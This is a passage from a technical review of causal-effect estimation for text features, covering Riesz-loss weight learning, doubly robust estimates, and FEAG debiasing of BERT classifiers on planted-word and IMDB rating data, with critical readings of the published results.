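The estimate is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either g or the weights are right. With a correct g, the residuals average zero for every kind of text, so wrong weights do no harm. With correct weights, the correction repairs any g, as in the table. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, give the exact bias when both are wrong:

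Bias = −E[(α(Z) − α₀(Z)) · (g(Z) − g₀(Z))]

Here α₀ and g₀ are the correct functions. Because the two errors multiply, two small errors produce a very small bias, but two large ones can still make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose someone using the classifier in the table also estimated the propensities as 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The largest weights would drop from 10 to 5, the correction would shrink to −0.24, and the final estimate would be 0.42.

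When propensities are near 0 or 1, small errors in estimating them can cause large errors in the estimated effect. If the true propensity is 0.05 and a network estimates it as 0.01, the weight of a text with T rises from 20 to 100. In a sample of 2,000 texts, one text with that weight and a badly predicted label can move the estimate by 0.05.

### Learning the weights without dividing

Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by adopting a method from Chernozhukov and colleagues, who train a network to output the weights directly. The method relies on the Riesz representation theorem. Given sufficient overlap, the theorem guarantees that there is one weight function α_R such that, for every function f with a finite mean square,

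E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = E[α_R(Z) · f(Z)]

The left side requires both versions of each text, while the right side uses only the existing version, multiplied by a weight. For the average effect, α_R equals the propensity weight above, so both methods estimate the same weights.

Ideally, the network's weights α would be as close as possible to α_R in mean squared error:

E[(α_R(Z) − α(Z))²] = E[α_R(Z)²] − 2E[α_R(Z) · α(Z)] + E[α(Z)²]

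This looks impossible to minimise, because α_R is unknown. But the first term doesn't depend on α, so we can drop it. The theorem takes care of the middle term. It holds for every suitable f, so we can put α itself in the place of f, which gives E[α_R(Z) · α(Z)] = E[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)]. What remains is the Riesz loss:

minimise over α: E[α(Z)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))]

Computing it takes only the network's own outputs for each text and its counterfactual input.

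To check that this gives the right weights, take all texts with the same X and propensity e. Let a₁ be the weight for those with T and a₀ the weight for those without it. Their average loss is e·a₁² + (1 − e)·a₀² − 2a₁ + 2a₀. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a₁ = 1/e and a₀ = −1/(1 − e). With e = 0.05, the weight for texts with T is 20, as before.

The large weights therefore remain, but the loss now penalizes errors in the weight itself. If the true propensity is 0.05 and a network predicts 0.01, cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, rises by only 0.04. The corresponding error in the weight, 100 instead of 20, raises the Riesz loss by 320, so training on the Riesz loss strongly discourages such extremes. With few training examples, the network may learn weights that are too small, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some bias in it.

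Bansal and Sharma's network has a shared encoder, either BERT or DistilBERT, that turns the text into a representation, and two linear heads that take this representation as input. One head outputs the label prediction g(Z) and the other outputs the weight α(Z). In training, each comment goes through the network with its own first word and with the opposite one, and the losses from both heads update the encoder. Bansal and Sharma then apply the trained network to held-out texts and put its outputs into the doubly robust formula.

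Chernozhukov and colleagues give a reason for sharing the encoder. They prove that, to estimate an average effect, g only has to use the information that determines the weights. Anything in the text unrelated to whether T occurs can't confound T's effect. They tested this on numerical data about 747 premature infants, with simulated outcomes. The root mean squared error was 0.15 with shared layers and 0.41 with two separate networks. It rose to 1.22 when they trained the shared layers on the Riesz loss alone and then froze them.

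### How large the errors were

Bansal and Sharma tested three effect sizes and three levels of overlap, with three random seeds for each combination. The table gives the errors in percentage points. "Propensity" is the doubly robust estimate with weights from estimated propensities, and "Riesz" is the doubly robust estimate with weights learned directly.

| True effect | Overlap | DistilBERT: direct | DistilBERT: propensity | DistilBERT: Riesz | BERT: direct | BERT: propensity | BERT: Riesz |
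|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 15.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 5.9 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.30 | 1% | 18.8 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 13.9 | 20.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.30 | 10% | 5.9 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
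| 0.50 | 5% | 11.1 | 36.1 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

The Riesz estimate had the smallest error in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its error never exceeded 3 points when overlap was at least 5%. In the setting that Bansal and Sharma later used to train classifiers, with an effect of 0.50 and 5% overlap, its error was 1.5 points with either encoder.

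The propensity estimate was worse than the uncorrected direct estimate in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case it was off by 62 points, more than the effect itself. In that case, subtracting the share of positive labels among "Untreated" comments from the share among "Treated" ones would have been off by about 27 points. Propensity weighting should help whenever its weights are roughly right, so the poor result may reflect this implementation more than propensities in general. A common safeguard is to cap extreme propensities, as Neubrander and colleagues do at 0.1 and 0.9, but Bansal and Sharma don't mention doing this.

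The results at 1% overlap are harder to interpret. With DistilBERT, the Riesz estimate was hardly better than the direct one for the two larger effects. With BERT it was almost perfect, a surprisingly large difference for such similar encoders. The error bars suggest that some of this success is an artefact of averaging. For BERT with an effect of 0.30, the reported error is 0.62 with a standard error of 5.31, but three absolute errors that average 0.62 can't have a standard error above 0.62. The 0.62 is more likely the error of the average estimate, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. If so, single runs were typically off by much more.

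Sample size also limits the precision of the estimates. At 1% overlap, only about 20 of the 2,000 test comments break the pattern. If the estimates came from those 2,000 comments, even perfect weights and the best possible predictions would leave a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 5 points at 5% overlap. Errors of only one or two points at 1% overlap are therefore probably due in part to luck.

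The validation losses also suggest that the weights were less accurate at low overlap. In this dataset, the lowest value the Riesz loss can reach is −1/(ε(1 − ε)), or about −11 at 10% overlap, −21 at 5% and −101 at 1%. The distance from that minimum is the mean squared error of the weights. Bansal and Sharma's networks reached about −10, −18 and between −61 and −69. (Two entries in their table seem to have changed places, since one of them is far below the possible minimum.)

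The test was also easier than working with real text in some ways. T was always the first word, so it was trivial to make an exact counterfactual input. The effect was the same in every comment, and the propensity took only two values, which depended on the output of a DistilBERT classifier. The results are good evidence that learned weights can beat estimated propensities under these conditions, but they don't show how well either would work when a word's effect depends on its context.

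### A second test, on film reviews

Bansal and Sharma planted only positive effects. Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, found in early runs that some networks could estimate either positive or negative effects accurately, but not both. They therefore planted both kinds in the IMDB collection of 50,000 film reviews, by putting words such as "asparagus" at the front of reviews. Their network also had two heads and an encoder based on DistilBERT, but in their most accurate setup they froze the encoder and trained only the heads.

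| Planted effect | Average estimate, linear sentiment head | Average error as a share of the effect | Average estimate, deeper sentiment head |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.474 | 10.9% | −0.074 |
| −0.25 | −0.274 | 9.7% | −0.055 |
| 0.25 | 0.271 | 19.6% | −0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.465 | 22.4% | 0.030 |

With a single linear layer as the sentiment head, the errors were 9.7% to 22.4% of the planted effect. With several layers, the estimates were close to zero whatever the true effect was. Frees and Pollack don't explain this failure, but overfitting is a plausible cause. A deeper head can memorise the labels of its training reviews using only words other than the planted one. The direct estimate is then near zero, and so are the residuals, so the correction, which relies on the residuals, adds almost nothing.

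The standard protection is cross-fitting, or training on one part of the data and computing the correction on another. Frees and Pollack list it as a future improvement. Chernozhukov and colleagues tested it with a version of their method that uses random forests instead of neural networks. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in about 95% of trials with cross-fitting and 83% without it.

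Frees and Pollack also tried training the two heads in alternation. The estimates varied less from run to run, but the errors grew to 20–28% of the effect. Giving each head its own encoder made the estimates inaccurate. Unfreezing layers of a shared encoder pushed the estimates outside the range from −1 to 1, which is impossible for an effect on a yes/no label.

The Riesz loss may explain that last result. For a single text that contains T, the loss is a₁² − 2a₁ + 2a₀, so lowering a₀, the weight of the version without T, always reduces it. a₀ stays bounded only because the network has to give similar weights to similar texts, some of which lack T. If the encoder is flexible enough to tell every review apart, this constraint can fail and the weights can grow without limit. Still, Bansal and Sharma trained their whole encoder, at a lower learning rate, and got usable estimates, so the problem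 is not inevitable.

Frees and Pollack conclude that their estimates are much more accurate than Bansal and Sharma's, whose errors they put at 31% to 59% of the true effect. Those figures match Bansal and Sharma's DistilBERT results at 1% overlap, where errors of 5.9, 16.5 and 15.6 points are 59%, 55% and 31% of the effect. The BERT errors at the same overlap are much smaller, about 27%, 2% and 3%. Frees and Pollack also used a DistilBERT encoder, so their choice of results is defensible, although they don't mention the others.

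The more serious problem with the comparison is that their task had no confounding. They added the planted word to a random half of the reviews, so the propensity was 0.5 for every review and the correct weights were 2 and −2. They then flipped labels until the difference in the rate of positive labels between the two halves equalled the effect they wanted. Subtracting one half's rate from the other's would therefore recover the planted effect exactly. They compare their results with the 1% setting because real reviews have very little natural overlap, but that is irrelevant when the word is placed at random. Their test measures how much error the network adds to an easy problem, but not whether the network can separate a word's effect from that of the text around it.

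The method was also sensitive to its settings. With the settings that had worked on film reviews, it got the direction and relative size of planted effects right on CivilComments, but overestimated the effects by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. Frees and Pollack recommend testing any such network on planted words in the same dataset before using it to estimate the effect of a real word, as they did with "love".

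### Whether real text has enough overlap

Anyone who plants a word decides how much overlap there is, but overlap isn't guaranteed for real words. Frees and Pollack acknowledge that it is very small or zero in long reviews. Uniqueness alone doesn't violate the overlap condition, though part of their concern is that no two reviews are alike, because a review that occurs only once, with the word "love" in it, could easily have occurred without that word. The difficulty is that its propensity has to be estimated from other reviews, so the estimate depends on which reviews the network treats as similar.

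Gui and Veitch argue that many overlap problems disappear if the analyst adjusts for less of the text. Only content that affects the outcome can confound, so the analyst can leave out anything that only helps predict T. They train a network to predict each text's outcome with T and without it. They then estimate the propensity from these two predictions alone and use a doubly robust formula. Two emails count as comparable, however different their wording, if they would get equally quick replies when both are polite and equally quick replies when both are rude.

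The test used 10,685 real reviews of music products. T was whether a review gave five stars or only one or two. The outcome was a number simulated so that T's true effect on it was either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average error was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for an estimate from the outcome predictions alone. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, so they understated the uncertainty.

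Neubrander and colleagues repeated the test on reviews of health products, where T was whether a review used words from a list of positive terms or a list of negative ones. With Gui and Veitch's method, only 2% to 6% of held-out texts had an estimated propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. Their own method, which masks the listed words, raised the share to between 87% and 98%. For a yes/no outcome, it reduced the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 under weak confounding and from 0.23 to 0.10 under strong. In one of four settings, a version of Gui and Veitch's method was slightly more accurate. Masking also can't create overlap when the rest of a text practically rules out a word, because the propensity will be close to zero either way.

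Erasing everything that predicts T doesn't work either, because confounders predict T by definition and are erased too. Neubrander and colleagues tried this with LEACE in a simulation with a true effect of 0.50, and the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* nevertheless reports large gains in simulations from a related step, which removes information about T from the representation before estimating the effect. That method is intended for controlled experiments, in which a language model generates different versions of a text and readers are randomly assigned to them. Such experiments have less confounding to begin with, so the step is less likely to remove something essential.

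Since no estimator can guarantee that it has adjusted for everything, Lin and colleagues measure how much an omission would matter. They show that

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

where σ² is the mean squared error of g and ν² is the mean of the squared weights. C_Y and C_D express how much the omitted parts of the text would add to predicting the labels and to determining the weights, and the analyst has to choose plausible values for them. In the example with a true effect of 0.10, σ is about 0.31 and ν about 3.3. An omission with C_Y and C_D both at 0.31 could then account for the entire effect. If T followed the rest of the text in 99% of cases instead of 90%, values of 0.18 would be enough.

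Lin and colleagues also suggest estimating the average effect only among texts that contain the feature, which requires a weaker assumption. These texts must have had some chance of occurring without the feature, but the other texts need not have had any chance of containing it. An analyst could estimate the effect of "kill" on the comments where it appears without estimating its effect on a happy anecdote. Even so, the estimate may be imprecise. Lin and colleagues applied their method to Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial had measured the true difference. With every representation of the text they tried, the 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero.

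Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, get their summary of the text from the language model that produces it. They ask Llama 3, an open model, to write a text or repeat an existing one word for word, and record the model's internal representation as it does so. A second network reduces this representation to the few numbers needed to predict the outcome, and they estimate the propensity from those numbers. In simulations based on biographies of political candidates, where T was military experience, their estimates had less bias than those from Gui and Veitch's method, and their confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) extends the method to sequences of features and also estimates the effect of where a feature appears.

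Imai and Nakamura still have to assume what they call separability, which means that the feature can be changed without changing anything else in the text that affects the outcome. For example, a biographer can leave out a candidate's military service and keep the rest. Word overlap between two sentences probably fails this requirement, because lowering it requires using different words.

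## Training a classifier to match the planted word's effect

An estimate of the planted word's effect is only useful for debiasing if a classifier can be trained to match it. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a match because, as Bansal and Sharma point out, many classifiers can reach about the same accuracy on a dataset while weighing its words differently. They describe two ways to steer training towards the right effect. One adds a penalty to the training objective, and the other adds relabelled examples to the training data.

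### A penalty on the gap between learned and target effect

For one feature with target effect τ*, the penalised objective is:

minimise over f: average over texts of [ℓ(f(X, T), Y) + λ · (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ*)²]

The first term is the usual training error. The second term, the penalty, is λ times the squared gap between the learned effect and the target. If the outputs are 0.70 with the feature and 0.40 without it, the learned effect is 0.30. With a target of 0.15, the gap is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.0225 times λ. With several features, the penalty is the average over them.

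Earlier methods used similar penalties, but a person chose the target. Garg and colleagues used a target of zero, penalising any difference in logits between a comment and its counterfactual input. Logits are the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. Because they worried that some pairs should have different labels, Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

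*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) penalises the squared distance between a word's attribution and a chosen target. The attribution is the share of the output that an explanation method credits to that word. Liu and Avci set the target to 0 for identity terms and to 1 for words they considered toxic. With the target of 0, the predicted toxicity of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while accuracy on the original task stayed at about 96%. The target of 1 helped when training data were scarce. Neither target was an estimate of a true effect, and an attribution compares a text with an uninformative baseline instead of a counterfactual input.

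In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) assumed that an expert knows something about a feature's true causal effect, such as that more running lowers body mass index. They penalised the network when the slope of its output did not match that knowledge. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) estimated the effect from the data instead and used the same squared gap as Bansal and Sharma.

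A nonzero target limits the classifier's outputs, because they are probabilities and f(X, 0) + τ* can't exceed 1. If the target is 0.50, the classifier can satisfy the penalty on a text only by giving it a probability of at most 0.50 without the word and at least 0.50 with it. The penalty also requires the same effect in every text, which suits the planted word but not a word whose effect depends on context.

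### Adding counterfactual inputs with new labels

Bansal and Sharma used the second approach for their experiments because they found it easier to optimise and to scale up. They call it Feature Effect Augmentation, or FEAG. After estimating the feature's effect, FEAG makes a counterfactual input for each training text, gives it a label that reflects the estimate, and trains a new classifier on both sets:

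minimise over f: average error on original texts + λ · average error on counterfactual inputs

With λ set to 0.1, an error on a counterfactual input counts a tenth as much as an error on an original text. A developer who wants a different target can replace the estimated effect with another number before relabelling.

Suppose the target is 0.15 and 60% of the texts without the feature have label 0. Adding the feature should raise the share of positive labels by 15 percentage points, from 40% to 55%. FEAG keeps every label that is already 1 and changes some of the 0s to 1. The fraction of 0s it must flip is:

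target / P(Y = 0 | T = 0) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

A quarter of 60% is 15%, as required. For texts that start with the feature and lose it, FEAG keeps the 0s and flips some of the 1s. The fraction to flip is now:

target / P(Y = 1 | T = 1)

If 80% of the texts with the feature have label 1, this gives 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%. Bansal and Sharma print P(Y = 0 | T = 0) as the denominator in both directions. In this example, that would flip 25% of the 1s and lower the share of positive labels by 20 points instead of 15. This error makes no difference on their planted data, where both probabilities are about 0.88. For a negative effect, the two values of the feature swap roles.

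The rule can't flip more than 100% of the available labels, so it fails if the target is larger than the share of labels that can be flipped. It also flips labels regardless of the texts' content. A friendly comment and a borderline comment that are both labelled 0 have the same 25% chance of becoming positive, although a real word would be more likely to change the borderline one's label.

Random flipping can distort effects even when the true effect is the same in every text. In the planted data, the true effect is 0.50, so FEAG flips 0.50 / 0.88, or about 57%, of the 0s when it changes "Untreated" to "Treated". The "Untreated" comments that were originally non-toxic all have label 0, so the share with label 1 rises by 57 points. Half of those that were originally toxic already have label 1, so their share rises by only 28 points. About three quarters of the "Untreated" comments were originally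 non-toxic, so the average rise is the correct 50 points, even though the rise is wrong for both kinds of comment.

FEAG's relabelled copies have a weight of only 0.1 each, so they change the training data mainly where the original data are thin. Of 100 comments that DistilBERT classed as toxic (its verdict, W, stands in for the writer's intent), 95 begin with "Treated" and 5 with "Untreated" at 5% overlap. FEAG adds an "Untreated" copy of each of the 95, with a combined weight of 9.5, so copies make up nearly two thirds of the total weight of toxic comments that begin with "Untreated". For toxic comments that begin with "Treated", the copies add only 0.5 to a weight of 95.

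### Results on the planted data

Bansal and Sharma ran the classifier tests with an effect of 0.50 and 5% overlap, using about 7,000 training comments and 2,000 test comments. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | BERT: total | BERT: average group | DistilBERT: total | DistilBERT: average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.77 | 51.00 | 87.92 | 51.40 |
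| FEAG, estimated effect | 87.62 | 52.39 | 87.75 | 52.49 |
| FEAG, zero effect | 87.01 | 51.95 | 86.74 | 55.52 |
| Deleting the word | 82.80 | 61.23 | 83.23 | 58.72 |
| Discarding examples to balance word and label | 68.27 | 57.66 | 69.01 | 59.08 |
| Group DRO | 66.02 | 59.69 | 64.87 | 61.26 |
| INLP | 57.54 | 56.92 | 50.28 | 50.14 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that FEAG with the estimated effect offers a good trade-off because it improves average group accuracy and barely changes total accuracy. They also report that a zero target does worse on both measures. This holds for the BERT averages, but the difference in average group accuracy is only 0.44 points, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.31. With DistilBERT, the zero target's average group accuracy is 3 points higher, a much clearer difference, and its total accuracy is 1 point lower.

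The improvement over ordinary training is also small in absolute terms. A BERT classifier trained to match the estimated effect gets about eight more minority-group comments right out of 2,000, and about eleven more majority-group comments wrong. Average group accuracy still rises because the minority groups make up only 12% of the comments but half of the average.

### Why a perfect classifier would score 50%

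Let q be the probability that a comment's original label was toxic, given its wording. The planting rule makes the probability of a positive new label 0.5q + 0.5 with "Treated" and 0.5q with "Untreated". Since q lies between 0 and 1, the first probability is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5.

A classifier normally picks the more likely label. Even a classifier that output the true probabilities would therefore label every "Treated" comment positive and every "Untreated" one negative, whatever else the comment said. It would be right on every majority-group comment and wrong on every minority-group comment, so its average group accuracy would be exactly 50%. Its total accuracy would be about 88%, the share of test comments in the majority groups, and no classifier can have a higher expected accuracy. Any classifier that meets the 0.50 target exactly in every text makes the same decisions,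 because of the restriction on probabilities described above.

The exception is when a comment's wording leaves no doubt about its original label. Then q is 0 or 1, and some of the true probabilities are exactly one half, so either decision is equally good in those cases. Someone who knew every original label and ignored the planted word would also be right about 88% of the time, but would have an average group accuracy of about 93%. So with an effect of exactly 0.50, following the word completely and ignoring it completely can have the same total accuracy, while average group accuracy is much higher when the word is ignored. Real comments do leave doubt, and ties broken by a trained network's small errors are little evidence of how well it has learned the effect.

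Bansal and Sharma also trained FEAG with the propensity estimate as its target. Although that estimate was off by about 31 points with BERT, the resulting classifier made the decisions that a perfect classifier would make. It followed the planted word in every test comment, for a total accuracy of 87.94% and an average group accuracy of 50.00%. The error was probably an overestimate, which would put the target at about 0.81. In that case, FEAG flipped more than 90% of the eligible labels to agree with the new word.

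An average group accuracy of 50% can also mean that a classifier has learned nothing. After INLP, DistilBERT labelled almost every comment 0. It was right in the two groups with that label and wrong in the other two, which gave it an average of 50.14%.

DistilBERT's higher group average with the zero target plausibly came from copying W rather than from learning the true effect. A classifier with a learned effect of zero has to rely on the rest of the comment, which reveals W. W matches the planted word 95% of the time and the original label about 78% of the time. A classifier that reproduced W would have a total accuracy of about 87% and an average group accuracy of about 56%. DistilBERT with the zero target scored 86.74% and 55.52%. W came from a DistilBERT classifier, so another DistilBERT could probably learn to imitate it. BERT with the zero target was right on only 4% to 7% of minority-group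 comments, compared with about 16% for a classifier that copied W, so it probably still relied on the planted word.

Deleting the word lowered total accuracy by about 5 points, but only about 1 point of that loss was unavoidable. A classifier could have recovered most of the information the word gave from the comment itself. The rest of the loss came from the networks not learning to read the comments well enough.

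### Average group accuracy rewards a different rule

Maximising average group accuracy sometimes requires predicting the less likely label. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) derives the best decision rule by correcting the predicted probability of each group for how common that group is. In the planted data, "Treated" comments with label 1 are about seven times as common as those with label 0, so each correct answer in the rarer group counts about seven times as much. The classifier should therefore predict label 1 for a "Treated" comment only if the probability of that label is above about 88%. At 85%, it should predict label 0, even though label 1 is more likely.

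A developer can apply such cutoffs without retraining the classifier. Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, trained image classifiers in the ordinary way and then chose a separate cutoff for each value of the feature. This improved accuracy in the worst group about as much as methods that modify training do. In the planted data, the true probabilities would give an average group accuracy of 50% with the usual cutoff of one half. Changing the cutoffs to 88% for "Treated" comments and 12% for "Untreated" ones would leave the learned effect at 0.50 but could raise that accuracy to as much as 93%, if the wording determined every original label.

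Group accuracy can change a great deal while the learned effect stays the same, so it is a poor measure of whether training brought that effect to its target. It is still a reasonable measure for someone who cares about errors in each group, whatever their cause.

### Better tests: probabilities and the learned effect

A classifier can also learn the wrong effect when its decisions are nearly perfect. After ordinary training, BERT was right on more than 99% of majority-group comments and less than 4% of minority-group ones, which is very close to the perfect pattern, but its learned effect was off by 17.4 points on average. The learned effect was probably too high, which would put it at about 0.67 instead of 0.50.

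Scoring the predicted probabilities would reveal some of this error. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better for both. For a borderline comment with q = 0.5, the true probability of a positive label is 0.75 with the planted word and 0.25 without it. The table compares three hypothetical classifiers.

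| Output with word | Output without word | Learned effect | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.198 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 75% | 0.245 | 1.16 |

All three classifiers have the same accuracy, but the one with the true effect has a better log loss and Brier score. Log loss is especially sensitive to overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that predicting 0.99 when the label is 0 gives a log loss of 4.6 and a Brier score of 0.98.

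Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy measures how good the decisions are if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, which makes one half the right cutoff. The Brier score averages over every possible weighting of the two errors, and so over every cutoff. This matters for toxic comments because a site that removes comments automatically may want a much higher cutoff than one that sends them to a moderator. At a cutoff of 0.8, for example, the first two classifiers in the table would treat the borderline "Treated" comment differently. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

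When overlap is low, an error in the learned effect can be hard to detect even with a probability score. The planted word agrees with W in 95% of the test comments, so a classifier can overweight one and underweight the other without changing its output except in the remaining 5%. If its probabilities there are off by 0.17, the Brier score for the whole test set rises by only about 0.0014, which would be hard to detect with 2,000 comments.

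The best test is to measure the learned effect in the same way as for the direct estimate. This requires no new labels, and because the true effect is 0.50 in every comment, the tester can check individual comments as well as the average. Checking individual comments would also show whether random flipping has made the effect too large in some and too small in others while keeping the average right.

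Kumar and colleagues reported such a measure, the change in predicted probability when the feature changes. On images of handwritten digits, most methods had similar average group accuracy, but rotating the digit, which should not affect the label, changed the predictions of their own method much less. On tweets, the method with the best average group accuracy relied on the irrelevant feature more than ordinary training did. The two measures can therefore rank methods in opposite orders.

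Bansal and Sharma measured the learned effect only for ordinary training, and used it as the direct estimate. They don't report it for any classifier trained with FEAG. They also don't report Brier scores or log loss on the test set. Their results show that FEAG with the estimated effect left total accuracy close to the maximum, but don't show whether it moved the learned effect from about 0.67 towards 0.50.

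A smaller planted effect would have made the decisions more informative too. Bansal and Sharma trained FEAG classifiers only with the largest of their three planted effects. With an effect of 0.30, a perfect classifier would label a "Treated" comment positive if q was above 29% and an "Untreated" one positive if q was above 71%. Its decisions would depend on the planted word only for comments with q between those limits, and it would have to use the rest of the text to identify those comments.

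## Film reviews: numeric ratings and the word "love"

People who write film reviews often include a score such as "8/10". Bansal and Sharma use these ratings as their main example of a feature that a classifier should neither ignore nor follow blindly. A rating of "8/10" may be the best clue to the reviewer's opinion when the prose is ambiguous, but it can push the classifier towards the wrong label when the prose is clearly negative. Bansal and Sharma chose the effect of the word they planted, but nobody chose the effect of a real rating, so there is no known value to check an estimate against.

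### How heavily classifiers rely on ratings

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a program that searches for small edits that reverse a classifier's prediction. They applied it to a RoBERTa-large classifier that was 95.9% accurate on IMDB film reviews. One review praised the film's acting, characters and humour and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" was enough to make the prediction negative. In 902 reviews where the program needed at most one edit for every twenty words, it removed and inserted ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. It replaced low ratings with high ones to make a prediction positive, and did the opposite to make it negative.

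In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating reversed 9% of the predictions. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r reversed 34%, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones reversed 38%. So BERT could usually reach the same label from the prose alone, but a contradictory rating outweighed the prose in about a third of the reviews.

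### Matching the rating's effect

For their own experiment, Bansal and Sharma selected IMDB reviews that contained either a high rating ("7/", "8/" or "9/") or a low one ("2/", "3/" or "4/"). They replaced the high ratings with the token "Treated" and deleted the low ones, so T = 1 means a high rating and T = 0 a low one. After they balanced positive and negative reviews, 1,354 remained for training. T alone predicted the label with 90% accuracy.

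The estimates of T's effect, in percentage points, were:

| Estimate | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 66.4 |
| Riesz | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Propensity | 45.1 | 56.9 |

The published group accuracies imply that the raw difference in positive labels between reviews with high and low ratings was about 76 points in the test set. The direct estimate, the effect learned in ordinary training, is close to that. Bansal and Sharma conclude that ordinary training gives the rating too much weight and that the Riesz estimate corrects this. The Riesz estimate also varied least between runs, though this doesn't show that it is accurate. Its standard error for BERT was 2.6 points, against 9.4 for the direct estimate and 10.1 for the propensity estimate.

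They then trained classifiers with FEAG, using the Riesz estimate or zero as the target, and compared them with other methods. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. They report the propensity target only for BERT.

| Method | BERT: total | BERT: average group | DistilBERT: total | DistilBERT: average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.98 | 56.25 | 89.30 | 62.42 |
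| FEAG, estimated effect (Riesz) | 89.38 | 63.36 | 90.15 | 67.34 |
| FEAG, zero effect | 89.33 | 68.00 | 88.36 | 72.40 |
| FEAG, propensity estimate | 88.81 | 71.21 | – | – |
| Deleting the rating | 78.71 | 76.83 | 75.46 | 73.81 |
| Group DRO | 82.25 | 73.40 | 76.17 | 74.27 |

With BERT, the zero target and the estimated effect gave nearly the same total accuracy (a difference of 0.05 points, or two correct answers over all three runs), but the zero target's average group accuracy was 4.6 points higher. With DistilBERT, the estimated effect gave 1.8 points more total accuracy than the zero target but 5.1 points less average group accuracy. The estimated effect did better than ordinary training on both measures with both networks, though the gains in total accuracy (0.4 and 0.9 points) are within the variation between runs.

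The propensity result suggests that chance played a large part. Its target of 45.1 lies between the other two targets, zero and 52.5, but its group accuracy was higher than both of theirs. If the target alone determined group accuracy, the result should have fallen between them.

The group accuracies are consistent with a test set of 1,168 reviews, although Bansal and Sharma give its size as 1,328. Of the 1,168 reviews, 63 had a negative label despite a high rating, and 77 had a positive label despite a low one. A rule that used only the rating would therefore have a total accuracy of 88.0% and an average group accuracy of 50%. BERT with ordinary training was only one percentage point better than this rule in total accuracy.

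A classifier that met the 52.5-point target in every review would always follow the rating, for the same reason as with the planted word. FEAG's classifier did not always follow the rating, since its average group accuracy was 63.36%. The learned effect either fell short of the target or was larger in some reviews and smaller in others, but telling which would require measuring it.

Deleting the rating gave BERT its best average group accuracy but lowered its total accuracy by 10 points. Much of that loss is probably due to the network's small training set. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDB dataset and reported about 88% accuracy on it with a linear classifier based on word counts, trained on 25,000 reviews. Ross and colleagues' classifier reached 95.9%. The comparison is rough because any ratings were left in the text for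 those classifiers, and their test reviews were not restricted to ones with ratings. Still, the prose of most reviews seems to be enough to identify the label, and a rating helps a classifier less when it can already predict the label well from the prose.

The coding of the ratings also limits how the classifiers could be used. If low ratings are removed, a review with a low rating looks the same as a review with no rating. A classifier trained this way would treat a missing rating as a sign that the reviewer disliked the film.

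### One target for very different reviews

Suppose a high rating raises the chance of a positive label by 0.4 in the quarter of reviews that are ambiguous and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The penalty from the previous section compares the learned effect with this average in every review. For a classifier with the correct effect in each review, the mean squared gap is:

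0.25 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.0225 + 0.0075 = 0.03

This is the variance of the effects. In general, the correct function incurs a penalty of λ · Var(τ(X)), where λ is the penalty's weight. A classifier with the wrong effect of 0.1 in every review would have a penalty of zero.

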